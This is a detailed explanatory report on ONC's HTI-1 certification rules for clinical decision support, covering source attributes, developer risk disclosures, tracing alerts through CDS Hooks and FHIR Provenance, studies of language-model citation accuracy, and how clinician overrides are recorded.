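Before 2021, the entry for external validity would have been empty or would have relied on tests arranged by Epic. A hospital would have seen an AUC of around 0.8 and no independent results. It would also have seen that the training data covered 405,000 encounters, were several years old and came from only three health systems. The hospital could not have learned from this that the model would miss two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan, but a careful committee would have had reason enough to test the model on the hospital's own patients before switching on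 the alerts.

The items that hospitals must take on the developer's word may still be correct. Epic has little reason to invent the number of health systems in its training data, and it could lose customers over a false statement. But the reported accuracy depends on many choices, such as how to define sepsis and which hours of a patient's stay to count, and a hospital can't tell from a single number what those choices were.

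### How developers must manage risk

Disclosure helps a hospital judge a tool, while intervention risk management is work that the developer has to do itself. The developer must analyse each predictive tool's risks in eight respects, which ONC took from the voluntary AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For a sepsis model they could mean the following:

- **Validity:** whether high scores go to the patients who really develop sepsis
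- **Reliability:** whether the model keeps working as expected from one day to the next
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with unusual patients, missing results or a new laboratory machine
- **Fairness:** whether it works worse for some groups of patients than for others
- **Intelligibility:** whether a nurse can understand what the score means and what raised it
- **Safety:** whether a wrong or missing alert could lead to harm
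- **Security:** whether an intruder could alter the model or its data
- **Privacy:** whether building or running it exposes patients' information

ONC says risk analysis could include estimating how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, who would suffer it and where it would come from. For mitigation, the second part, ONC's suggestions include ranking risks by seriousness, controlling changes to the model, retesting it at intervals, bringing in subject experts, and having a way to switch off a tool that people are using for the wrong purpose. The third part, governance, covers the company's policies and controls, which must include how it acquires, manages and uses data. ONC also encourages developers to set out who is responsible for each tool and how staff can take a problem to management.

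The regulation requires all three parts but leaves most of the content to developers. They don't have to follow the federal framework or any other, or review risk information from other companies. A developer that builds another firm's language model into its product must manage the risks of the resulting tool, but the criterion doesn't require it to read that firm's risk assessment. ONC only recommends some guidance on third-party software, including bank regulators' material on models bought from outside suppliers.

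Each developer must publish a summary of its practices at a web link that opens without a login, a form or any other condition. This is the only part of HTI-1's disclosure for decision support open to patients, journalists and researchers as well as customers. To protect trade secrets, the developer can leave out code, tuning, parameters and details of how it chose its variables.

### What developers have published

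Epic's summary, released in March 2025, describes its practices as of October 2024. It covers all eight characteristics and includes some specific commitments. Expert reviewers approve the risk analysis before the company releases a predictive tool. If Epic investigates a concern about a tool and finds something significant, it publishes the finding to every organization that uses the tool. Quarterly or twice a year, Epic evaluates the models it developed and decides which to improve or retire.

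Much of the rest depends on the customer. For validity, Epic relies on clinical experts and on tools that let a health system test a model on its own data. For reliability and robustness, it offers monitoring tools that detect when a model's inputs have drifted from their usual pattern. For fairness, its tools can split a model's results by demographic group. These tools are useful, and local testing is the best kind, but it requires staff, and a hospital with no data scientist may never use the validation tools it has.

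The document is also vague in places. Epic says that it "may use" the listed processes for high-risk models, and that the depth of analysis is proportional to factors such as complexity and intended use. The document doesn't name the sepsis model or any other, and it gives no test results. It describes how Epic approaches risk in general, but not what Epic found when it analysed a particular tool. HTI-1 allows this because the public summary has to describe practices, and results belong in the source attributes.

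Other companies have taken broadly the same approach. eClinicalWorks' *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024) is a six-page policy document that the company says covers each of its predictive tools. Practice Fusion's *pDSI Intervention Risk Management Summary* starts with a risk analysis by a team from several departments, and refers to the federal risk framework and the qualities that ONC wants users to judge, such as fairness and safety. Oracle Health describes an internal review of all AI and machine learning in its healthcare products. This review is broader than HTI-1 requires, because some of that technology presumably falls outside the definition of a predictive intervention or outside Oracle's certified software.

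The summaries have some value even when they are general. If a company publicly commits to evaluating its models twice a year, its customers can ask about those evaluations. But the summaries follow no common template, so a hospital comparing two developers' approaches to fairness has to search two differently organized documents and interpret what each company left out.

### How certification bodies check compliance

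The criterion has no test procedure, so the certification body's main initial check is whether the developer "attests conformance", in ONC's words. The body may ask for supporting documents, but ONC doesn't require it to.

The certification body has firmer duties for the public risk summary. It must review the summary before issuing a certificate and post it on the Certified Health IT Product List. However, ONC has not said how detailed a summary must be, and it tells developers that they can decide what would be useful. A reviewer would therefore find it much harder to reject a summary for being vague than for having a broken link or no section on governance.

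Developers must also follow a user-centered design process for new functions. ONC expects them to test those functions with users where the old criterion had nothing comparable, and it gives editing the source attributes as one example. A developer may therefore need to show that people can use the screen that shows the attributes, but nobody has to check that the attributes are correct.

After certification, surveillance is the main safeguard. A certification body investigating a complaint can check whether the right users can open the attributes, whether any mandatory fields are empty, and whether the developer updated an entry after learning of a new test. But it would struggle to show that a reported AUC is wrong, because it doesn't have the test data. Without a minimum standard, it also has no basis for objecting to an accurate figure that shows poor performance.

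Complaints about the attributes would have to come from people who can see them, usually hospital staff. They have other priorities, and a hospital that finds an empty field will probably call the company before it contacts the certification body. An outside researcher could complain about a public risk summary, but would usually need a hospital's cooperation to find problems in the attributes.

### How complete the disclosures are

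Before HTI-1, developers gave customers documents about their models voluntarily. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (2022), Lu, Callahan, Patel and colleagues compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with 220 separate items requested by 15 sets of expert guidelines on reporting clinical models. For a typical model, the documents covered only around 40 percent of the items that applied. They often lacked information needed to judge a model's reliability and fairness.

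The study shows that voluntary documentation left large gaps, even at Epic, which has more resources than almost any competitor. It doesn't show that Epic was concealing something or that the models were bad. No developer had agreed to satisfy all 15 overlapping guidelines at once, and the guidelines were mostly for researchers writing journal articles. HTI-1's list is far shorter than 220 items, but it made several of the missing topics compulsory, including fairness in the developer's own test data.

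*Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements*, a preprint, reviewed the public risk reporting of 35 developers under HTI-1, covering risk analysis, mitigation, governance and eight other attributes. The reporting was often incomplete and varied substantially in structure and detail, yet all 35 developers were certified as meeting the requirements. The preprint recommends a standard format and more rigorous review by the certification bodies.

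ONC intended some of that variation. It told developers that they could choose their own level of detail, and a company with one simple risk calculator has less to report than Epic does. Omissions are harder to excuse, because the regulation requires an analysis of each of the eight characteristics it lists. An outside reader can't tell whether a developer skipped an analysis or did it and left it out of the summary. The certificate was a poor indicator of whether a developer had reported its practices in full.

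The preprint covers only what developers published about their risk management. A similar count of the 31 source attributes would be more informative, since they include each tool's measured accuracy. But the attributes are inside the software that hospitals use. Researchers would need access through several hospitals, with products from different developers, to count how many fields contain a useful answer and how many are marked "Unknown".

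## How one recommendation is traced to its source

Even a complete set of source attributes describes a tool only in general. A hospital can read where a sepsis model's training data came from and how accurate the developer found the model to be, and still not know why a particular alert appeared for one patient. Because people use "source attribution" for both kinds of information, they can easily overestimate what certification covers.

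Until 28 December 2026, HTI-1 requires a model card, a general description of the tool that is the same for every patient. Explaining a single alert requires a trace, a record of what produced one output for one patient. A developer can write the model card once and revise it occasionally, but software has to create a trace every time the tool runs.

### What a trace contains

For the sepsis alert, a useful trace would include:

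- the tool and its exact version
- the data it used, with the time each value reached the software
- the output, such as a score of 7
- the threshold in force at that moment, such as 6
- any guideline or document behind the advice

The times in a chart can mislead someone tracing a recommendation. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 1:50, the model runs at 2:15, and the laboratory releases the result at 2:40. If the chart lists the result under 1:50, someone who reads it a month later will probably assume that the model used it, even though it wasn't available when the model ran.

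Version changes cause a similar problem. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model gives one patient a score of 7 on 3 March and another the same score on 17 March, and both scores trigger an alert. On 10 March, the developer installed a version retrained on newer data. Of the patients the old version scored 7, 12 percent developed sepsis, compared with 25 percent of those the new version scores 7. The alerts look identical on the screen, but the second patient is about twice as likely to develop sepsis.

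In June, a safety committee reviews the first alert, which the doctor overrode. The tool's description now lists the new version's training data and accuracy, because the developer has kept the entries current, as HTI-1 requires. The committee could easily conclude that the doctor dismissed a one-in-four risk, when the risk was closer to one in eight.

An archive of old descriptions would help only if the committee also knew which version was running on 3 March. The 31 attributes don't include a version number, though a hospital could add a field for one. The installation date might show which version was running, unless the hospital ran both for a while or changed its threshold in the same month. Written rules need version records too. If the hospital raises the kidney threshold in its metformin warning from 30 to 45, a reviewer who reads only the current rule will misunderstand why no warning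 appeared for earlier patients with values between 30 and 45.

### The source field on a CDS Hooks card

Some alerts come from outside the health record software. The software can request them using CDS Hooks, a technical standard published by HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data. When a doctor is about to sign the metformin order, the record software can send a request to an outside dosing service. The request includes a unique identifier for that call, identifies the patient and the user, and often contains data that the service specified in advance, such as the latest kidney result. The service returns one or more "cards", which the software can show to the doctor.

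HL7's *CDS Hooks* requires every card to have a source field, which should give the primary source of the guidance but amounts to a very brief description of the tool. The only mandatory part is a short label, such as HL7's example "Zika Virus Management". The service may add a web link, an icon and a topic, but HL7 intends the link for general information about the organization or data set behind the card and tells services not to use it for details about the patient's case.

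The card has no field for a model's version or the threshold it applied. A service could write both into the card's free-text details, but the record software may hide them until the doctor clicks, and free text is hard to search across thousands of alerts. The card's identifier, which HL7 suggests for auditing and for matching later feedback, is optional.

A hospital could still build a fairly good trace by storing each request with the card that came back, since the request often contains the kidney result. But the standard also lets a service look up more of the patient's data directly, if the hospital grants it access, and those values don't appear in the original request. The hospital would need to log those lookups too, and to ask the service's operator to report the version with every card.

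### FHIR Provenance and HL7's label for AI-generated data

FHIR, another HL7 standard, divides health data into units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a care plan. The Provenance resource records who or what produced another resource, when, and from which inputs. Among existing standards, it comes closest to a full trace.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for software developers, has two levels. At the basic level, software that follows the guide must attach a label with the code AIAST to any resource that AI produced or changed. The label takes little space to store and is easy to check, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

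The more detailed level uses Provenance. For the sepsis score, the record could point to the stored score, the time the model ran, the model's name and version, its model card, the vital signs and laboratory results the model received, and the nurse who checked the output. For a language model, it could also include the prompt (the instructions and text given to the model). Because this level is optional, HL7 warns that software should not treat a missing Provenance record as a sign that no AI was involved.

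The guide labels data in the record, so there may be no resource to label after a doctor closes an alert unless the software saves the score or the alert. The Provenance profile also has no dedicated place for an alert threshold, though a developer could probably attach it as another input.

| Item needed | Source attributes | CDS Hooks card | HL7's AI Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Yes | A short label | Yes |
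| Version | Not on the list | No field | Yes |
| Input data and times | Only the kinds of data | Not on the card; some may be in the request | Yes, if the software links them |
| Output for this patient | No | Yes | Yes, if the software saves it |
| Threshold | Not on the list | No field | No dedicated field |
| Guideline or document | Yes, for evidence-based tools | Optional link | Yes, if the software links it |

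The guide is also new. HL7 had not yet published an official version when it put a draft to ballot in January 2026, and the working text still changes regularly.

### What certification requires

The decision support criterion does not require a trace from a recommendation to its source. The closest requirement is for feedback data on evidence-based tools. Since January 2025, this data must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any user feedback, the user, the date and the location, according to ASTP/ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024). A developer may add the version, the input values and the threshold, but can certify without them. The criterion requires no such record for predictive tools, which change more often and are harder to reconstruct.

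The certification program covers CDS Hooks in a separate criterion for "workflow triggers", which ONC added in its 2025 rule, HTI-4. Drummond Group's *What You Need to Know About the HTI-4 Final Rule* describes it as the criterion previously known as Clinical Decision Support Hooks. A developer that certifies to it must show that its software can register with an outside service, prove its identity and send a request for decision support, according to ASTP/ONC's *Workflow triggers for decision support interventions*. Unlike the main decision support criterion, it has a test procedure, which ONC published in September 2025. The criterion covers the record software that receives cards, but the outside service that fills in the source field doesn't need to be certified.

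Certified software must handle basic provenance, because the national data standard covers which organization wrote an item and when. This information can show which hospital a laboratory result came from, but not which version of a model used it. The decision support criterion doesn't require HL7's AI label or its more detailed Provenance record.

### When a language model cites the literature

Whoever wrote the rule for the metformin warning chose the supporting guideline at that time, so a committee can check it once. A language model may cite different references each time it answers a doctor's question, so someone has to check the source of each answer.

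*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. Readers can easily confuse these questions, but a working link proves only that the source exists.

Models still invent references, especially when they generate them without searching for sources. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned off web search and asked three models for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care. Of the 300 references, 28 percent did not exist and 55 percent had at least one error. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8 percent of its references, GPT-5.3 27 percent and Grok-4 50 percent. Three of the invented references had an identifier that led to a real paper.

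That test was deliberately hard, since a clinical product would normally search a database first. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) left web search available and collected 2,736 references for questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. They classed 7 percent as fabricated and found every detail correct in 49 percent. Both figures probably make the references look somewhat worse than they are, because the graders counted papers missing from PubMed as fabricated and wrong page numbers as errors. But they didn't check whether the papers supported the recommendations.

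A correct answer is weak evidence that its references are accurate. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 outscored senior trainees on an orthopaedic examination but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, and did so in both right and wrong answers.

### Whether the citation supports the claim

The best-known test of whether sources support a model's answers is SourceCheckup, an automated system that compares statements in each answer with the sources cited. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models on 800 medical questions, checking 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but its sources did not support about 30 percent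 of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors checked the results independently and agreed with the overall finding.

Newer models do better on an easier task. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models relevant sections of four heart disease and diabetes guidelines and asked 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. Each model had to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation, so that a doctor could check the answer without opening another document. (Whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation also matters under the FDA's rules.) The researchers then measured how many claims had a genuine quotation and how many of those quotations supported every detail of the claim.

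| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotation | Claims fully supported after a search of the sections provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
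| deepseek-v4-flash | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| glm-5.2 | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| glm-4.7-flash | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Nearly all of claude-opus-5's quotations supported part of the claim, so its low score doesn't mean that it made up most of its medical content. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant woman should be counseled about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but the quotation it attached covered the aspirin and not the week. The last column shows that the missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had read, so much of the problem was that its quotations stopped too soon. Most models also scored higher when the researchers explicitly asked for quotations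 that covered every point.

These percentages aren't comparable with SourceCheckup's, because Zhang and colleagues supplied good sources and judged only the quotation. Scores would probably be lower on real questions, some of which no guideline covers.

Whether a source supports a claim is partly a matter of judgment, too. In tests of *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical model, two physicians and an automated judge assessed the same cited claims. They disagreed most about small inferences, of which the physicians accepted 82 percent and the automated judge 68 percent. One such inference cites a source that advises against a drug when kidney function is below 30 to support the claim that a patient at 72 needs no dose adjustment. Most doctors would find this reasonable, but the same reasoning is riskier for a patient at 35, since a source on when to avoid a drug may not cover when to reduce the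 dose.

The same tests suggest that training can make citations more reliable. The physicians found that citations failed to support 29.9 percent of claims from a version trained only to get answers right, compared with 5.2 percent from a version also trained to cite faithfully. The sample deliberately included extra suspect claims, so the gap between the versions is more informative than either rate.

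### Whether the source is good enough

A model can report a source faithfully and still have picked a poor one. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models with web search, on questions from many fields including medicine. About 31 percent of citations distorted the source, and 27 percent came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did better on one problem tended to do worse on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8 percent of the time and distorted sources 42 percent of the time, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30 and 12 percent. A hospital that tests for only one of these problems could easily choose the wrong product.

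Specialized products may select better sources, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, with answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on every measure, by the widest margin on source quality. But in the main analysis they saw the answers without citations, so they were judging how well sourced an answer seemed. The questions also came from OpenEvidence's users. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed on which was easier to verify little more than chance would predict.

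### How citations affect doctors

A citation that seems to support a wrong answer can do more harm than no citation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent, even though they judged only about 61 percent of the cited sources to support the model's answer.

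When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the model's answer persuasive may have judged its citations more generously. Still, the difference is large enough that a hospital reviewing such an error should want to see the passage the physician saw, not just the paper's title.

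Tracing a recommendation would also require the model's version, which may be unavailable. The ChatGPT interface that Bernstein and colleagues used didn't show the exact model version, which search provider it used or how it chose its results. A doctor using that interface could save the answer and its references, but couldn't record which version of the model produced them.

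## What an override is and what must be recorded

A complete trace shows why an alert appeared for one patient, but a hospital needs a record of what the doctor did next to learn whether she agreed with it. Since 1 January 2025, HTI-1 has required certified software to support such a record for evidence-based interventions. That requirement stays in the regulation at least until HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026.

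### Overrides and the responses that look like them

A response counts as an override only if the advice appears on the clinician's screen, she takes it in, and she chooses something else. Software can log the display and the choice, but a reviewer has to infer from her clicks whether she read the warning.

Suppose that on 2 June 2026, a doctor at a Chicago hospital orders metformin for a patient whose latest kidney function estimate is 27, below the rule's threshold of 30. At 9:14 the metformin warning appears with three buttons: "Cancel order", "Order anyway" and "Remind me later". The table lists seven things that could happen next, only one of which is clearly an override.

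| What happens | Likely entry in the alert data | What would reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Override:** she reads the warning, judges that the kidney injury has passed, and orders anyway | "Overridden", perhaps with a reason | Her reason, or a newer test result |
| **Dismissal unread:** she clicks "Order anyway" without reading | "Overridden", probably without a reason | The time between display and click |
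| **Deferral:** she clicks "Remind me later" | "Deferred", or "overridden" if the software has no such category | A second display of the same warning |
| **Acceptance:** she cancels the order and prescribes another drug | "Accepted" | The new prescription |
| **Acceptance without action:** she cancels the order, then enters metformin again on a screen where the rule doesn't run | "Accepted" | The second metformin order |
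| **Later action:** she orders anyway, phones the pharmacist, and cancels the order at 9:50 | "Overridden" | The cancellation |
| **Never seen:** the hospital is testing the rule silently, so no window opens | A note that the rule ran, or nothing | A log of what the software displayed |

Someone reading only the middle column couldn't distinguish the considered override, the unread dismissal and the order cancelled at 9:50. Timing helps identify the unread dismissal, since nobody can read a drug name, a laboratory value and an alternative in half a second. But a doctor who has seen the same window forty times may recognize it by its shape and already know her answer, so a fast click is only weak evidence that she didn't think.

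Action taken after an override is harder to classify. In the example, the warning probably worked, because the doctor called the pharmacist and the patient never received the drug. To find such cases, a hospital has to check what happened to each order and set a time limit for counting a cancellation as a response to the warning. Most reviewers would accept a cancellation 36 minutes later. If the doctor cancels the next afternoon, after a new laboratory result, the warning may not have influenced the decision.

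Clinicians are most likely to accept advice without acting on it when the advice calls for a further step. If the window said "repeat the kidney test before prescribing", a clinician who clicked "Accept" would still have to order the test, unless the button also ordered it.

A clinician may also miss advice because the software sends it to a pharmacist or puts it in a side panel that the clinician never opens. ONC has long counted these less prominent forms of advice as decision support. In the 2015 rules, it dropped the words "automatically" and "trigger" from the old criterion because some advice appears on a dashboard or waits until a user selects it. If a clinician doesn't respond to advice on a dashboard, the clinician may have disagreed, agreed but had no action to take, or been looking at another screen.

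Some alerts, known as hard stops, don't allow an override. Their data will show no overrides, even if doctors regularly get around them by ordering the drug another way.

### The six fields

The feedback duty in 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)(ii)(C) requires the data to include at least the intervention, the action taken, any user feedback, the user, the date and the location.

The action field matters most for identifying overrides, but ASTP/ONC set no fixed list of values for it. The agency gives examples (viewed, accepted, declined, ignored, overrode or modified) and notes that the right choice will probably depend on what the tool is for. "Modified" suits an order set, where a doctor may keep nine of ten suggested orders and remove one. But the explanation doesn't distinguish "declined" from "overrode", so one developer could easily record a click as "declined" that another would record as "overrode".

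It is also unclear how much the software must record automatically. The duty is to "enable a user to provide" feedback. On a narrow reading, a developer could add a small comment button to each alert and create a record only when somebody presses it. ONC's examples suggest a broader reading, because a doctor who ignores an alert isn't going to report that she ignored it, so the software would have to detect it. Under the narrow reading, a hospital would have comments from the doctors most annoyed by the alerts but little information about how everyone else responded.

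The hospital decides who may export the data, a group the regulation describes as "a limited set of identified users". Sensible choices would include the pharmacist who maintains the drug alerts and an analyst in the quality department. The doctor whose responses are recorded might not be included. The requirement does not give access to patients or outside researchers, who would have to ask the hospital.

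The export must be in a "computable format". ASTP/ONC's 2023 proposal said this means the same as "machine readable", a stricter test than "digitally accessible". A scanned report of last month's alerts is digital, but an analyst would have to extract every row before counting anything. A plain table that a spreadsheet can open would presumably pass. ASTP/ONC did not propose a particular layout, so a hospital group that uses two companies' software may have to reconcile different column names and different terms for the same user actions.

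ONC wanted a computable export so that hospitals could combine the responses with other data, such as the patient's diagnosis, the information the tool used and the output it gave. Surprisingly, the six fields don't include the patient, and they include the date but not the time. If a doctor overrides the metformin warning for three patients on the same ward on the same day, and gives no reasons, an export with only these fields would contain three identical rows, and nobody could match them to the right charts. A well-designed product will store a patient or order number anyway, and ONC's stated purpose implies one. Even so, a hospital should check that the export includes one before relying on the certificate.

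### What the duty leaves out

The certification rules apply to the software, not to the doctor, so she can dismiss every warning without giving a reason and not violate them. The regulation requires her feedback only "if applicable". A hospital can make the reason field mandatory, but doctors then tend to enter any reason, whether or not it is true.

ONC has long been wary of compulsory explanations. When it first proposed recording responses to all decision support, in the Federal Register (2015), it said it would not encourage software that interrupts doctors to document a reason "just to meet this criterion". The worry is reasonable, because every extra click takes time from the patient, and a doctor who has to justify forty overrides a day will soon pick the quickest menu item rather than the most accurate one.

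The feedback data also omit patient outcomes. They can show that a doctor prescribed metformin against advice, but not whether the patient was harmed, was fine, or never took the drug. Hospitals have to learn this from later laboratory results, diagnoses and readmissions, which is another reason to want a patient identifier in the export.

Nobody has to send the data to ONC. HTI-1 created a separate duty, the Insights Condition, which requires developers to report on how people use certified software, but ASTP/ONC initially focused those reports on interoperability, the exchange of records between systems. ONC therefore can't use either duty to learn how often clinicians nationwide override a given kind of alert.

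The criterion doesn't require hospitals to share the data with the tool's developer either, and it gives the developer no right to the data. Suppose a company supplies the metformin rule to 200 hospitals, and doctors at most of them override it because the rule uses test results that are months old. Each hospital might see a few dozen overrides with varying explanations, but the company could spot the fault quickly if it saw all of them together. A contract could provide for sharing, and some hospitals will call the company themselves.

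The six fields also describe responses to a warning and don't include how many times the software showed it. So a hospital that finds 50 overrides can't tell whether doctors rejected nearly every warning or only a small fraction of them, unless the software also logs warnings that drew no response.

### How ONC came to require it

ONC's first decision support criterion, from the start of the certification program in 2010, required software to track and report the number of alerts a user responded to. That count would not have shown a hospital which alerts doctors followed. The functions ONC set out in 2012 covered other matters, such as showing the source of the advice and adapting it to the patient.

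In 2014 ONC raised the subject again, this time for alerts about conflicts between two drugs or between a drug and an allergy. ONC was considering whether a future edition could require software "to track user responses", according to a passage quoted in the American College of Physicians' comments (Basch, 2014). Other commenters urged ONC to go further and cover decision support of every kind.

ONC took both suggestions in March 2015. Its proposed 2015 Edition would have required software to record at least one action taken in response to an interaction alert, and who took it. A separate criterion would have applied the same rule to all other decision support. A user could then have called up a display or report of the responses. ONC deliberately didn't specify which actions the software had to record, who should see them or what a hospital should do with them. It also asked whether to limit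 the requirement for interaction alerts to the most dangerous combinations.

Under the proposal, a product that recorded only whether the doctor had viewed the alert could have passed, because ONC gave viewing as an example of an action. ONC acknowledged that some commenters thought the function burdensome to build, but expected the gains in quality and safety to outweigh the burden.

The American College of Physicians (2015) took a middle position. It blamed interaction alerts for most alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to warnings because they are too frequent. It opposed any requirement for extra structured documentation but liked the idea of software that could capture a reason or comment. Nine years later, HTI-1 came close to this position by setting requirements for the software but not for doctors.

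ONC dropped both parts of the proposal in the final rule that October. It explained in the Federal Register (2015) that many commenters supported the general goal but said existing systems already offered many ways to document decisions about alerts. They also said that doctors and hospitals didn't need the function to qualify for the Medicare incentive program. ONC added that developers could now put more effort into other requirements, especially those that help systems exchange records. Leaving the criterion for interaction checks unchanged also kept it eligible for gap certification, which lets a developer rely on earlier test results instead of testing the same function again.

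The commenters' argument had two weaknesses. If most products could already record responses, a requirement to record one action would have added little work for developers beyond the testing. The incentive program was also a poor measure of usefulness, since a hospital may want to know which alerts its doctors reject even if Medicare doesn't require that information.

By 2023 ONC no longer accepted that the market had solved the problem. It wrote that some providers had built ways to collect feedback, but that the function was "far from commonplace". ONC based this on conversations with interested parties, not a survey, so its claim isn't strong evidence that the 2015 commenters were wrong. Both accounts could be true if many products let a doctor type a reason, but few gave the hospital a usable file of what all its doctors had typed. ONC also cited newer research suggesting that simple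 feedback loops can make decision support safer and more effective. It wanted hospitals to see how often and in what circumstances users override a tool.

| | March 2015 proposal | April 2023 proposal | HTI-1 final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | All decision support, plus drug interaction checks under their own criterion | Evidence-based and predictive interventions | Evidence-based interventions only |
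| Minimum record | One action and who took it | Intervention, action, any feedback, user, date, location | The same six fields |
| Form | A display or report that people can read | A computable export | A computable export |
| Access | Left open | Users | A limited set of identified users |
| Outcome | ONC dropped it in October 2015 | ONC adopted a narrower version | Duty from 1 January 2025 |

Between 2015 and 2023, ONC's plan changed from a report for people to read to data for analysts to process. This was probably the most useful change for a hospital with thousands of alerts a day, because nobody can review that many responses by scrolling.

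### Why the duty stops at evidence-based tools

None of the reasons ONC gave in 2023 was specific to evidence-based tools, though it later agreed with commenters that feedback suited them best.

That view is reasonable, at least for some tools. The metformin warning recommends a specific action, so a doctor either follows it or doesn't. A sepsis score of 7 may mean only that someone should take a closer look at the patient. A nurse who does so, finds him well and does nothing more has used the score properly, so recording an override would be odd. Software that requires a response to every score would collect a lot of data with no clear meaning.

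The case is much weaker when a model produces an alert that proposes treatment, because a doctor can accept or reject that alert as easily as the metformin warning. ONC's plan to match responses with a tool's inputs and outputs also seems better suited to models than to written rules. A pharmacist can find a fault in a rule by reading it, but a fault in a model may show up only when someone compares many predictions with what clinicians and patients did next. ONC could have required feedback for predictive tools that recommend an action and exempted those that only display a score. Sorting tools into these two groups would have added work for developers, but they already had to decide which tools were predictive.

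### Where drug interaction alerts stand

Interaction alerts were the original reason for the recording function, and in 2015 ONC proposed putting it in the interaction criterion. In 2023 ONC put it only in the decision support criterion. Strangely, that criterion's wording leaves it unclear whether the feedback duty covers interaction checks, as described earlier.

The metformin warning falls under the duty on either reading because it compares a drug with a laboratory value, not with another drug or an allergy. It is unclear whether the duty also covers, for example, a warning that metformin conflicts with another drug on the patient's list.

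The doubt may matter less in practice, because a developer that already records responses to pop-up windows has little reason to exclude interaction alerts, and hospitals would object if it did. But if a hospital found interaction alerts missing from its export, it would have difficulty persuading a certification body that the developer had broken a rule.

### How the response reaches an outside service

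When the record software runs the rule itself, it can write the doctor's response straight into its own database. If the warning comes from an outside service through CDS Hooks, the doctor still clicks a button inside the record software, and the service receives the response only if the software sends it.

HL7 provides a feedback function for this purpose. In the metformin case, the dosing service returns a card with a unique identifier and can include a list of override reasons. The doctor clicks "Order anyway" and may pick a reason. The record software then sends the service a message with the card's identifier, the outcome, the time, and any reason or comment.

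HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback definitions* allows only two values for the outcome, "accepted" and "overridden". If the outcome is "accepted", the message must also list the suggestions the user accepted. (A suggestion is an action the card offers to carry out, such as replacing metformin with another drug.) Vetter (2020) explained the logic in *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, on HL7's public discussion forum: users can override a card, but they can accept only the suggestions on it, not the card itself.

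When a card carries a warning and no suggestions, the software can't report the outcome as "accepted", because there is no accepted suggestion to list. This is true even if the doctor reads the card and cancels the metformin order herself, as the service advised. If she orders the drug anyway, the software can report an override. The developer of a service that sends plain warnings could therefore receive mainly reports of overrides, and might conclude that the warnings are less useful than they are.

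The two values also can't express most of the seven cases in the metformin example. According to project notes for CDS Hooks, a user may ignore a card, but the message has no outcome for that or for a deferral. The software can report an unread dismissal as an override without a reason, and a considered override looks the same if the doctor is too rushed to give one. If the card had no identifier, which is optional, the software sends nothing.

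Detail can get lost even when the doctor accepts a suggestion. Strickland (2021) pointed out in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request* that the message identified the accepted suggestion but not the specific follow-up. If a card suggested a broad category and the doctor chose one item from it, the service would receive no record of which item she chose.

HL7 has had some trouble interesting services in this information. Cardon (2019), in *Hook-response*, asked how a service could find out what users did with its suggestions. Another forum member replied that an earlier draft had included an analytics function. HL7 had removed it in 2018 after hearing that services weren't using it. Interest evidently revived by 2020, when HL7 accepted a request to add override reasons to the standard's example, on the grounds that they were an important part of the feedback.

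HL7's message goes to whoever runs the service, while HTI-1 certification requires an export for the hospital's chosen users. A developer can't meet that requirement just by sending the message, because the message has no fields for the user or the location. But the record software already has both and can save them when the doctor clicks.

### One override in three records

Hospitals also keep a security audit log, which people sometimes mistake for a record of overrides. It records who opened, changed, printed or deleted a patient's information, and when, so that the hospital can investigate snooping, theft or tampering. Separate criteria require certified software to support the log and protect it against alteration.

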